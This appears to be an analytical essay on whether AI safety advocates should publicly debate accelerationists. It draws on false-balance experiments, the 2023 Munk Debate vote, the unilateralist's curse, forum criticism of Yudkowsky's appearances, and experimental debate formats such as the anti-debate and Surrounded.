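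Participants rated their attitude to vaccination (or to climate action) and their own intention to act, both before and after the discussion. Schmid and Betsch then pooled the experiments using *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

The effect size g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, then multiplied by a correction for small samples that is very close to 1 when there are a hundred or more people. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine experiments that used different scales. In an invented example, if the average intention fell from 60 to 52 on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, g would be −8/25, or −0.32. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

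| Comparison | Attitude (g) | Intention (g) |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Advocate answers, compared with no advocate | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both rebuttals, compared with only one | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The first row averages all four versions. The damage was greatest in the version without an advocate, and either kind of rebuttal reduced it. The figures for using both rebuttals are small enough to be due to chance, so an advocate who is good at one has no clear need to learn the other.

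Some earlier research had suggested that correcting people can backfire by making them cling to their beliefs, but Schmid and Betsch found no sign of this. The denier did the most damage among people who had little confidence in vaccines and among American conservatives, and the rebuttals helped those groups most. Schmid and Betsch had not planned the experiments around these comparisons and call them only suggestive, but the comparisons give an advocate no reason to avoid a sceptical audience.

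However, rebuttal usually did not repair all the damage. In five of the six experiments, the discussion tended to leave people less favourable to the scientific position even when an advocate took part. Schmid and Betsch therefore warn advocates not to expect too much. They conclude that not turning up seems to be the worst choice unless the advocate's refusal would cause the organisers to cancel the debate. In that case the advocate should refuse, because then nobody hears the denier. They also accept that an advocate may have to stay away when the format isn't serious, which 47F's debate with Yudkowsky arguably wasn't.

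These results describe what people felt immediately afterwards. Nobody checked whether the effects lasted a month, and an intention to get vaccinated does not always lead to a vaccination. Schmid and Betsch looked for the reason the rebuttals worked, for example by asking how persuasive each speaker seemed, but did not find one.

### Warnings and extra experts

Two of the same researchers repeated the basic result in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020). The participants, 887 students at German universities, watched a mock television discussion about dysomeria. In all three experiments, the denier again did damage and an advocate's reply again reduced it, though in the smallest experiment the effect on intentions could have been due to chance.

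The researchers mainly wanted to know what the organisers of a discussion could do. They first tried outnumbering the denier. Some students saw three advocates and three deniers, while others saw five advocates and one denier. In the first two experiments only one person on each side spoke, and in the third everybody did. Outnumbering the denier made no detectable difference to the students' views, even though about four in five could later say exactly how many advocates there had been. An early sign that it helped when an advocate also replied did not hold up in the larger experiments.

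Warning students beforehand worked better. In the second and third experiments, half of them first read a short explanation of false balance, while the others read a neutral text about data protection. The first group learned that such discussions can be falsely balanced, but not that the coming one was. Students who read the warning lost less confidence in the vaccine and less of their intention to get it. In the second experiment the warning also protected their general attitude to vaccination, but in the third that effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The warning helped about equally whether or not an advocate spoke.

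The warning had a smaller effect than a reply from an advocate. In the third experiment, the reply accounted for 12.9% of the variation in how intentions changed (leaving aside what the other factors explained), compared with 1.8% for the warning. In the second, the figures were 7.8% and 3.7%. Schmid and colleagues note that the students they tested were better educated than most people and that the warning might work less well on others.

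### How far this applies to AI

The participants had general opinions about vaccines, but they could not have had a settled view on dysomeria because the disease is invented. They therefore resemble an uncommitted audience more than most people who watch AI debates do.

In other ways, the experiments were very different from a debate with an accelerationist. The denier read out two arguments, the advocate answered them, and the exchange ended. Hotz and Verdon, by contrast, answered back, changed the subject and asked their own questions. The scripts also gave the advocate the last word on each argument, which no real opponent will reliably allow.

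The science was also settled, so the researchers could fairly describe any shift towards the denier's view as damage. But AI experts are divided, and a listener who shifts towards the accelerationist's view may have heard a good argument. A warning about false balance would mislead listeners if it implied that nearly all experts expect catastrophe.

In the vaccine experiments, the denier warned of a danger and the advocate said that people need not worry. These roles are reversed in a debate about AI, so the accelerationist can use technique rebuttal too. If an advocate says that nobody should build superhuman AI until someone can show that it's safe, the accelerationist can call this an impossible expectation and point out that no technology is ever completely safe. The advocate could answer that aspirin went through safety tests and cannot kill everyone, but only if there is time.

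The climate experiment is a closer match because the denier argued against acting on a danger. He made people's attitudes to climate action worse but had no detectable effect on what they intended to do. Rebutting his techniques protected attitudes (g = 0.40), whereas facts alone made no detectable difference (g = −0.04). The experiment had only 148 participants, so it can't establish much, and the uncertainty around the estimate for facts is wide enough to include a useful benefit. Still, advocates who plan to rely on facts about AI should know that facts alone had no detectable benefit in the most similar case.

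### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The audience voted before and after at least one large public debate on AI risk. The motion at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against.

Neither opponent belonged to e/acc. Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. LeCun expected human-level AI eventually but thought people would build it to be docile. He was closer to the accelerationists, because he wanted open development and worried that too much caution would stifle innovation. The vote is therefore evidence about debating sceptics, and an audience might well react differently to someone who claims no particular allegiance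 to biological life.

Before the Munk Debate on AI, about 67% of the audience supported the motion. But 92% said the debate might change their minds, so most of them were uncommitted even though they had picked a side. The audience then moved slightly towards the sceptics, though accounts differ on how far. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 percentage points, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives 4, and a viewer on the safety side who analysed the debate recorded a fall in support from 67% to 61%.

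The final vote was unreliable. The voting page failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. It isn't known how many did. If 300 people replied, the margin of error would be more than 5 points either way, which is larger than the official swing. People who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. The organisers had also got a count wrong in 2018, when they announced that Steve Bannon had won over an audience and then corrected the result to no change.

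Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret because, as a commenter pointed out, the side with more supporters at the start has more of them to lose. If 10% of each side switch, the supporters of the motion lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, so they fall from 67% to 63.6%. That is a swing of about 3 points, even though both teams were equally persuasive. Nor does a net swing of 3 points support the statement in a Munk Debates notice (2023) that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, because many more people could have changed their minds in both directions.

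The swing was small for the series. Across the 33 main debates with a recorded result between 2008 and November 2026, the median swing was 6 points, and two reached 28. Munk audiences can therefore shift substantially in an evening, but this one apparently did not, despite saying that it might. Later main debates have been about politics and foreign policy, so there has been no second vote on AI.

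People on the safety side disagreed about whether they had lost. The viewer who recorded the 6-point fall thought they had, and compared the debaters to someone who warns people that their building is on fire and fails if a few more of them then decide to stay inside. Another replied that both sides could claim victory, since most of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and that the real benefit was making extinction a normal subject for public debate. Munk Debates shared a headline from the Canadian outlet The Hub that also led with the majority who saw a threat.

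A listener could accept LeCun's argument, vote against the motion and still want strict rules for AI, whereas the comparison with a fire depends on the assumption that anyone who votes no will oppose doing anything about AI. The vote therefore doesn't measure support for what advocates want. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would keep AI under control, while Bengio and Tegmark said that people must recognise the threat in order to control it. Someone could similarly say that fires rarely destroy whole cities nowadays, but only because cities have fire brigades and building rules.

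Viewers offered several explanations for the swing. Some complained that Bengio and Tegmark never described step by step how a catastrophe would happen. Others replied that audiences look for holes in any specific story. One sceptic of AI doom thought that Tegmark's repeated demands for probabilities would irritate anyone outside his own circle, and that Bengio did best because he was calm, admitted uncertainty and concentrated on people misusing AI. The viewer who thought Bengio and Tegmark had lost suggested that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun seem moderate. These are all guesses by people who already had strong opinions, and a swing this small and uncertain may need no explanation.

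### When a debate does more harm than good

The advice that Schmid and Betsch give about cancelled debates depends on what the audience would have heard otherwise. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the uncommitted people who would watch a debate fall into two groups:

- **A** is the number who would hear the accelerationist anyway, for instance in an interview where nobody objects.
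- **B** is the number who will hear him only because the debate happens, for instance because they came to see the advocate.

Suppose that hearing the accelerationist unopposed lowers a person's support for making AI safe first by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that hearing him in a debate lowers it by only 6. The debate then leaves support 4 points higher for each person in the first group, and 6 points lower for each person in the second, than it would have been without one. If A is 30,000, the result depends on B as follows.

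| B | Saved among A | Lost among B | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | +60,000 |
| 20,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 | −120,000 |

More generally, if an unopposed appearance loses the advocate u points per listener and a debate loses d points, the net effect of debating is A(u − d) − Bd. As long as d is positive, the advocate should accept only if B/A is less than (u − d)/d. With the numbers above, debating does net harm once B exceeds two-thirds of A. If refusing would cancel the event and nobody would hear the accelerationist elsewhere, A is zero and the debate can only do harm.

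The answer depends heavily on the advocate's skill. If good preparation reduced the loss of support from the debate from 6 points to 3, the debate would prevent a 7-point loss for each person who would have heard the accelerationist anyway, and B could rise to 70,000 before the advocate should refuse. If the advocate were good enough to leave listeners 2 points more supportive than before, d would be −2. The debate would then increase support in both groups, so it would be worth doing however many extra viewers it attracted.

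The decision therefore depends heavily on whether d is positive, and there is little evidence on that. It was usually positive in the experiments, where the advocate was defending settled science. The Munk vote suggests that d was small in a debate with respected sceptics, and perhaps zero after allowing for the larger side having more supporters to lose. Neither result is strong evidence about a debate with Verdon.

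A and B are easier to estimate. A counts only people who will watch the debate, and most of Andreessen's huge audience will never see an episode of Doom Debates. If an advocate joins him on a programme where he was going to appear anyway, A is large and B is limited to the extra viewers the advocate attracts. Many of those viewers will already agree with the advocate, so the accelerationist is unlikely to move them much.

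When Yudkowsky debated 47F, A was close to zero because hardly anyone watching would have heard 47F otherwise, so Yudkowsky had almost no harm to prevent. The debate probably did little damage, because 47F made so few arguments about AI. The calculation leaves out any standing 47F gained from appearing with Yudkowsky, which would count against the debate.

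## What one advocate's debate costs the others

Viewers who are new to AI safety may take an advocate they see in a debate as typical of everyone who worries about AI. If he comes across badly, other advocates may find it harder to get people to listen, even though they had no say in whether he accepted the challenge.

There is some evidence that this kind of damage spreads. In experiments by Mutz and Reeves, people who watched actors argue rudely lost trust in politics generally. But those experiments weren't about campaigns like this one, and a newcomer who dislikes one advocate may just think he is odd.

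### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, and some estimates are too high. A harmful action will happen if even one person overestimates its value badly enough. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic person decides for the group. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits before him.

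Suppose that N people independently judge a harmful proposal, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example, the proposal's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person goes ahead only if they overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Good proposals don't have this problem, because somebody will almost certainly recognise their value and act.

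A person can allow for the curse by asking what the proposal would be worth if he were the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious he should be if good and bad proposals are equally common and people's errors are as large as the typical differences between proposals. The only person who could act should do so on any estimate above zero, but one of four people who could act should do so only if his estimate is above 1. They also suggest that people share their reasoning first, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Those who lose the vote can still believe they were right, as long as they don't act on it.

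### How well the curse fits debates

47F needed only one advocate to accept his challenge. Shapira had already volunteered, and would probably have debated him if Yudkowsky had refused. Refusing denies someone like 47F a debate only if every other advocate he would settle for also refuses, and those who refused can't undo a debate once it has happened.

In other respects, debates don't fit the model well. The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but an unknown opponent would gain more standing from debating Yudkowsky than from debating Shapira. A debate's value also depends on the advocate's skill. An advocate who keeps accepting debates may be overestimating their value, but he may also be good at them, so his eagerness is weaker evidence of a mistake than Austin's was.

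Opponents also choose which of the willing advocates to debate, and the model leaves this out. An accelerationist could pick the weakest one, though Verdon apparently didn't when he agreed to debate Leahy.

The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. In the debate with 47F, Yudkowsky received $10,000 and Shapira's channel got an episode that people talked about for weeks, while other advocates shared any damage to their reputation. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post criticising the idea, pointed out that the model no longer implies too much action if people have different aims. That is true of the model, but here the private benefits encourage advocates to accept, just as optimism does. Asking an advocate to doubt his own estimate won't help much if he accepts because he gets the benefits and others bear part of the harm.

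The post argues that people mostly invoke the curse to stop others from acting, and that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already do plenty to stop them. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their advice. They suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that earlier ages may have been too deferential for other reasons.

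The debate between Bill Nye and Ken Ham is a more relevant test. A vote among biologists might well have stopped Nye, yet some who had opposed the debate later said they had been wrong. The case shows that the majority can misjudge a performer it doesn't know well, but not that a vote would have been a mistake, because Ham may have gained from the debate too.

A vote is also worth less if the voters have copied their opinions from each other. One reader of the critical post imagined a population in which 90% of people take their views from the same guru. Anything the guru approves of would then look like the majority's choice. Many safety advocates learned the subject from Yudkowsky, so a poll of them on whether he should debate would contain fewer independent opinions than voters. Shared opinions also weaken the curse, because ten advocates who all make the same error are no more likely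 than one to include someone who is too optimistic about debating. The reader's advice was to form opinions independently and then act as a group.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks it matters much less where institutions catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. He considers the curse more serious for new technologies, poorly regulated activities and small risks of disaster, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

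A debate about AI is much less dangerous than AI itself. Nobody licenses or tests advocates before they speak publicly, so Armstrong's first safeguard is missing, but other advocates can give better interviews the following week. Bostrom and colleagues also expect the curse to be milder when people can reverse the damage. Advocates therefore have reason to consult a few colleagues before accepting a debate, preferably some who tend to disagree, but this hardly justifies giving the whole movement a veto.

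It is also unclear who would vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among the people able to act, though they mention reasons to include everyone the decision affects. Verdon and 47F would want to debate only a few advocates, but a debate could damage the reputation of anyone who works on AI safety or argues for it.

### Should Yudkowsky stop appearing in public?

*Please be serious*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, is a complaint from that wider group. Its author is not a public figure. The post credits Yudkowsky with a large part in building the field, but asks him to keep writing and stop making public appearances.

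The author observes that respected people are usually choosy about whom they appear with, because their reputation is valuable and farces like the debate with 47F damage it. A charismatic speaker with excellent credentials might withstand that damage. The author thinks Yudkowsky can't, because he never finished high school, is not very charismatic and often wears strange clothes. He wore a steampunk costume, in the style of Victorian science fiction, for the debate with 47F. The author argues that new audiences will judge him by such things, so even his better appearances hurt the cause.

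If the debate with 47F was a farce, as the first part of this argument claims, Yudkowsky should avoid similar debates. Even a reader who thought the costume made him look original agreed that he should probably not appear with anonymous opponents. But the author wants him to give up interviews and debates altogether, and that conclusion depends on the claims about his credentials, manner and clothes, which were what readers mostly disputed.

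One reader replied that Yudkowsky is a famous public intellectual who founded an AI nonprofit and wrote a well-known book, which are much rarer achievements than a college degree. That is true, but they help only with viewers who know about them, and a degree is easier to recognise. A host can fix that by mentioning the book. The same reader considered Yudkowsky an experienced and fairly charismatic speaker, and saw no one else who was clearly better at explaining the argument.

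The author suggested Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares knows the arguments equally well, and the author finds him a little more charismatic. The reader guessed that Yudkowsky would rank in the top tenth of the population as a public speaker, and was willing to bet on the result of a poll but not to run one. If Soares is available and equally willing, how Yudkowsky compares with him matters more than how Yudkowsky compares with most people. But a host who invites Yudkowsky may not want Soares, in which case the alternative to Yudkowsky is no advocate.

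Another reader compared Yudkowsky to Richard Stallman, the eccentric programmer who founded the free software movement. That movement also had more conventional spokesmen at the same time. The reader argued that conventional spokesmen will reach most of the audience anyway, and someone like Stallman attracts the outliers they miss. The reader has "no love for Yudkowsky" but thought the outliers he attracts have been unusually good at spreading his ideas. The author replied that most people understand little about AI safety, so it makes more sense to appeal to the general public than to steampunk enthusiasts.

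The comparison with Stallman is more convincing for people who have already seen the conventional spokesmen. Someone who has heard Bengio warn about AI on the news probably won't take Yudkowsky as typical, but someone who comes across Yudkowsky first might. Free software is also a mixed precedent. In 1998 some of its supporters adopted the name "open source", largely to make it more attractive to businesses.

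### Clothes and view counts

Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's clothes do any harm. One suspected, but admitted having no proof, that people now distrust polished professionals who have trained to sell nonsense convincingly, so a more casual speaker may lose nothing. The author wondered whether this reader lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and said that many people in Florida, where the author is from, would accept casual clothes in a debate but would find Yudkowsky's outfit distracting. That is also only an impression, but distrust of polish might help someone in a T-shirt without helping someone in a steampunk costume. An experimenter could test this by showing strangers the same interview with the speaker in different clothes.

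Another reader thought ordinary clothes would help Yudkowsky slightly, but not enough to justify asking a tired man to give up harmless fun, though this reader would have agreed with the author if Yudkowsky were meeting the president. The author replied that Yudkowsky has worn normal clothes before, so doing it again wouldn't be much of a sacrifice. This seems right, and it makes changing clothes the easiest part of the author's advice to follow, and Yudkowsky could do it without giving up speaking.

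The reader who defended harmless fun also noted that the video had only about 17,000 views, so it probably did little damage. The author replied that critics can still point to the recording whenever they want to portray Yudkowsky as an unqualified grifter. A short clip could also reach more people than the original. But a small audience weakens the case for having accepted the debate, because a debate that few people watch cannot persuade many. The same reader thought the debate may have been a bad decision and probably wasn't worth $10,000 to Yudkowsky, even for his own enjoyment.

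*Please be serious* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that he might change his clothes if they ever looked like "the difference between death and life", though he would more likely withdraw from public view. The post takes him to mean that humanity is probably doomed, so his reputation hardly matters and he may as well take the money. But the quoted words suggest that he doesn't think his clothes affect the outcome much. They don't mention money or say that the situation is hopeless. His critics should therefore try to show him that his clothes do matter. He may disagree with the post less on this than it implies, since by his own account good evidence might even lead him to do what it asks.

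The complaints about the debate don't seem to have made Shapira choosier. Later that month, Shapira invited viewers with "heterodox" opinions to call in and use the show as their platform.

### The r/samharris poll

The author's only figures on Yudkowsky's credibility come from a poll on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the podcaster Sam Harris. Of the 571 people who answered whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, 300 (52.5%) said no. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, too large to establish that most people felt this way. This sample was also limited to forum readers who chose to answer, and those with strong opinions about Yudkowsky were probably more likely to do so.

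The reader who defended Yudkowsky's credentials thought the result was good for him, because it is an achievement to be taken seriously by nearly half of respondents when arguing for a surprising and alarming conclusion. The author objected that the poll had not asked whether people agreed with Yudkowsky. The author takes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig fairly seriously, for instance, while rejecting his arguments for God. This distinction is a good one, but respondents may not have made it. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is absurd could easily answer no without having any opinion about Yudkowsky's manner.

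The poll didn't measure persuasion, and r/samharris isn't a general audience, though the author calls the poll the best available evidence on whether Yudkowsky persuades one. The author also presents it as a sign of scepticism that existed before much of the press attention, so it can't show what effect the costume or the debate with 47F had. Supporting the advice that Yudkowsky should step aside would also require comparing him with someone like Soares.

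### Tribal conflict and Leahy's manner

Some people on the safety side worried about a different cost after Leahy debated Verdon in 2024. One reader feared that fighting e/acc was drawing safety advocates into the habits of a culture war, which could damage their judgement and perhaps future AI policy. The online community around LessWrong had mostly avoided such fights by ignoring provocation. The reader thought its members found this harder with AI because they cared deeply about both the subject and what outsiders believed.

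The reader proposed that advocates publicly correct bad arguments from their own side whenever they would correct an opponent for the same mistake. Corrections by well-known advocates would matter most, because more people see how they behave. Someone in the same discussion soon did this on a small scale. A commenter had argued that only the calmest and most polished speakers should represent AI safety, citing the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television and the public stops listening. Another commenter replied that the conclusion might be true, but that a film isn't evidence for it.

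*Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) similarly advises people to be "surprising validators", who say so when the other side is right. When people sort themselves into two exclusive camps, each camp finds it easier to stereotype the other, and the conflict is more likely to become destructive. Acknowledging when the other side is right may also encourage colleagues who privately agree but think they are alone. The paper mainly discusses the quarrel between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear a catastrophe, but says the lessons also apply to e/acc and its opponents.

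A safety-side commentator who took notes on the debate between Leahy and Verdon praised Verdon's questions and called Leahy's remark about state violence a mistake. Admitting a mistake like this gives opponents something to quote. But if advocates don't correct each other, they will probably hear about their mistakes from opponents, and may dismiss the criticism as an attack.

It isn't clear that debates cause much of the tribal conflict. The worried reader thought the conflict was centred on Twitter, though it had also spread to other sites and to real life. Leahy and Verdon were civil on stage, so an advocate who wanted to avoid the conflict would gain more by leaving Twitter than by turning down a debate like theirs.

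Another reader disliked Leahy's "culture war-esque public persona" and doubted that it would do more good than harm. They thought people might look back and admire it if everything turned out well, but that it made a good outcome less likely. The reader recalled that fairly minor faults in Yudkowsky's manner in the 2000s had led about a dozen people to spend far too much time hating him, while few people online bothered to attack Bostrom. The reader thought Yudkowsky had since worked hard on those faults.

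The comparison with Bostrom supports the criticism only weakly. He is best known for books and papers, so he has had fewer chances to annoy people in live arguments, whatever his manner. The reader's general point is still plausible. A friendly advocate makes fewer personal enemies, and enemies who attack him for years will probably attack his colleagues too. But a more accommodating opponent than Leahy might not have pressed Verdon hard enough to get his concession about his values.

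Other members of LessWrong have tried to strengthen Yudkowsky's reputation by backing him openly. *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* aims to make it widely known that many of the forum's users support the book. One reason it gives is that outsiders who wonder how seriously to take the book may look at what LessWrong, the community Yudkowsky founded, thinks of it. Such a statement makes him look less isolated, but it also ties the forum's reputation more closely to his, so an embarrassing debate could hurt its members more.

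## Which opponents, formats and alternatives to choose

A common middle position is for advocates to debate some accelerationists on certain terms and answer the rest in other ways. An opponent may reject the terms, so each one should address an objection to debating.

### Choosing an opponent

An advocate might agree to debate only opponents who have already published a position, go by a name they plan to keep, and have their own audience.

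An opponent's weak arguments are easier to expose if they are already published, because the advocate can prepare for them and quote them. Hotz put his best arguments in a blog post the day after he debated Yudkowsky, too late for Yudkowsky to question him about them in the debate. But opponents don't always stick to what they have published. Verdon had a manifesto and still switched between modest and bold claims on stage.

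An opponent with a lasting public identity should be less aggressive, because the recording will affect their reputation. *Do you want to do a debate on YouTube?*, an appeal for volunteers to test a new format, blames bad debates partly on people who only want to win. It asks for debaters who care somewhat about the truth and are known for being open and polite. The identity can be a pseudonym. Lumpenspace uses one, but he has 22,000 Twitter followers and writes a newsletter, and Shapira had seen him in person at a conference. He had also organised a conference himself, where by his account accelerationists and "doomers" got on well. But an opponent known for insults may want to protect that reputation, so it matters what the person is known for.

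An opponent with his own audience has less standing to gain from the advocate, and many of his listeners would have heard him anyway.

Lumpenspace met all three requirements and 47F met none, which fits how differently their debates went, but two cases are weak evidence. The requirements would also exclude unknown people with good arguments, who need some other way to be heard.

### Money in escrow

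47F offered a different kind of proof by putting $10,000 in escrow. Shapira described the money as a sign of good faith, but the contract set no conditions on how 47F behaved, so once the debate began, he had nothing further to lose by refusing to argue.

A $10,000 payment is a useful filter only if sincere challengers are more willing to pay than insincere ones. If one challenger in five wants a real argument, and half of each group would pay, then one in five of those who pay wants a real argument, the same share as before. Sincere challengers may well be less willing to pay, since someone with a serious argument can publish it for free and hope for a reply, while someone who mainly wants to be seen with Yudkowsky has few cheaper ways to do it. The sum also means less to a rich person, and Shapira thought 47F was obviously well off.

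Escrow deters idle challengers and pays the advocate something for his time, though Shapira thought Yudkowsky's time was worth far more than $10,000 an hour. A deposit would be a better test of good faith. The challenger would get his money back if he kept to the agreed subject and answered questions about it. Both sides would have to trust whoever judged whether he had, which could be difficult with someone as suspicious of his host as 47F was.

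### What Shapira and Lumpenspace settled

Shapira's debate with Lumpenspace, which he published on 7 May 2026, lasted about an hour. They soon found that they disagreed about the orthogonality thesis. To test Lumpenspace's view, Shapira described a "goal engine", a program that works out how to achieve whatever goal someone gives it. He asked at what point it would get bored and stop if its goal were to fill the universe with tiny paperclips.

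Lumpenspace said that no such program would ever exist. He argued that intelligence is for choosing between goals, and that nothing combines godlike means with "insect-like ends". He pointed out that more complex animals have more varied goals and change them more easily. Shapira replied that clever people often devote themselves to one simple thing, such as making perfect sushi. Lumpenspace doubted that a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann would have wanted to be the world's best sudoku player.

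Nearly half an hour later, Lumpenspace told Shapira that an AI *could* pursue an uninteresting goal, but that AIs seeking more intelligence would outcompete it. This is weaker than claiming that such an AI is impossible, because a paperclip-making AI that would lose to its rivals could still be dangerous if it had a long enough lead. Shapira did not point out the change and answered that an AI could make itself more intelligent purely to produce more paperclips. Lumpenspace replied that nature has always turned means into ends, so an AI that sought intelligence as a means would come to want it for its own sake.

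He cited humans' use of contraception as evidence that intelligent creatures outgrow the goal of copying themselves. The example supports his opponents at least as much. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who avoid it, and many advocates fear that AI developers will likewise produce something other than what they trained for.

They also spent about ten minutes on whether an AI could secretly build microscopic robots and kill everyone at the same moment. Lumpenspace thought this was physically impossible because the robots would need energy and some way to communicate. Shapira conceded that killing everyone in the same second would be tricky and suggested the same week instead. But Lumpenspace didn't claim that this would save us. "Humanity can die in other ways," he said. Like Hotz's argument about the prisoner's dilemma, this argument took up a good part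 of the debate but could not have settled whether people are safe.

Near the end of the debate, Shapira said he wasn't sure they'd had time to find the exact crux. They then agreed on how to state it. Shapira thinks an AI can keep improving itself without changing its goal, while Lumpenspace thinks the improvement itself changes the goal. Neither named an observation that would change his mind. When Shapira asked, Lumpenspace said that Shapira was "socially stuck" and would not change his mind. Shapira resented the remark but otherwise considered the debate civil and in good faith.

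An hour of courteous discussion with a suitable opponent established what the two men disagree about and led one of them to soften a claim. Yudkowsky got less than that from 47F. The discussion would have been more useful if they had reached their final statement in the first ten minutes and spent the rest of the time on evidence for it.

### The anti-debate

Some formats are designed to change what debaters are rewarded for. In April 2026 the poker champion Liv Boeree released an "anti-debate" between Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and whistleblower, and Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. She asked them whether governments should regulate advanced AI or leave it to markets and technology executives. Ball is an opponent on policy and has no connection to e/acc. The producer Stephanie Lepp devised the format. *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* (Boeree, 2026) divides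 it into the following stages.

| Stage | Minutes | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 13 | Make their own case |
| Rebuttals | 6 | Answer the other's case |
| Free debate | 11 | Argue directly with each other |
| Steelmanning | 9 | State the other's view at its strongest |
| Red-teaming | 6 | Criticise their own arguments |
| Synthesis | 26 | Look for a solution that satisfies both |
| Closing statements | 8 | Sum up |

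The first half hour is an ordinary debate. The next three stages take about 40 minutes and address the complaint that debaters never admit a weakness in front of an audience. Both debaters have to criticise themselves, so neither looks like the loser for doing so. Systems Souls Society, which has a separate project called the antidebate, lists similar complaints about ordinary debates, including that they overvalue speed and encourage speakers to play to the crowd.

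There is little evidence yet that the format works. Boeree (2026) called it experimental in *Anti-Debate* and asked for suggestions. She also asked which speaker people had found more compelling, the question an ordinary debate encourages.

Kokotajlo and Ball were also an easy pair to test it on because they had already appeared together on Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* to discuss what AI companies should disclose. Ball can evidently argue well under ordinary rules too. He opposed a ban on superintelligence in a conventional debate with Max Tegmark, which Shapira called high-quality in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*.

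Steelmanning would probably be the most valuable stage of an exchange with an accelerationist. An opponent has to learn the advocate's view before he can state it fairly, and 47F apparently hadn't learned it. If the opponent gave a caricature, the advocate could immediately say what was wrong with it, and any listener could notice.

However, the format strengthens the objection about standing. The advocate has to present the opponent's best case and then spend 26 minutes looking for common ground, which suggests that the truth lies somewhere between them. That suggestion is reasonable for Kokotajlo and Ball, since a government can adopt some regulations and not others. It is less reasonable if the dispute is over whether losing humanity would matter. An advocate debating Verdon could keep the steelmanning and leave out the search for common ground, or limit that search to his economic claims.

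### Surrounded by challengers

On 6 June 2026 Shapira tried a format called Surrounded at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. It comes from the YouTube channel Jubilee, and in it one person debates a whole group in turn. Shapira defended three claims for 15 minutes each:

1. Godlike superintelligence is coming soon.
2. Humanity won't align the first superintelligences.
3. Even if people do align them, the resulting balance of power will be lethal.

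Anyone could line up to challenge a claim. When about half the audience members raised their flags, Shapira's producer called the next challenger. The recording Shapira (2026) published has ten turns of roughly two to five minutes, and the flags ended at least six of them.

No challenger could dominate for long under these rules. If 47F had been a challenger, the audience could have removed him soon after he forfeited. But the flags don't apply to the person in the middle, so they wouldn't restrain an accelerationist who took that seat.

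The format was surprisingly good at exposing a weakness in Shapira's own argument. In his third claim, he assumed that several rival powers would each control a superintelligence. A challenger called William replied that if the first superintelligence is aligned and has even a month's lead, it will use the time to stop dangerous rivals from appearing. Shapira said he tended to expect AI to improve very fast once it could improve itself, which makes William's scenario more likely. Two challengers later, a man called Marius said Shapira hadn't really answered William and needed to justify his assumption about rivals. Shapira admitted that he hadn't made the assumption clear. When asked whether one company would probably win the race, he said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

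A single opponent might have dropped an unanswered question, but here the next person in the queue could take it up. The gap doesn't refute Shapira's overall case, because he thinks the second claim is enough for doom by itself. But the objection was fair, and the people who raised it would not have met the requirement to have a following.

The flags sometimes cut off something worth hearing. A challenger called Ishan said he saw no evidence that AIs would tend towards killing humanity, and the audience ended the turn when Shapira had only just begun to answer. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest*, which appeared a year earlier, says the main problem with Surrounded is that the crowd often removes good debaters because it disagrees with them. Shapira told the challengers not to take the flags personally, since some people were probably tired of his own answers. The voters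 had also chosen to attend a session about AI doom, so their patience is a poor guide to an uncommitted audience's.

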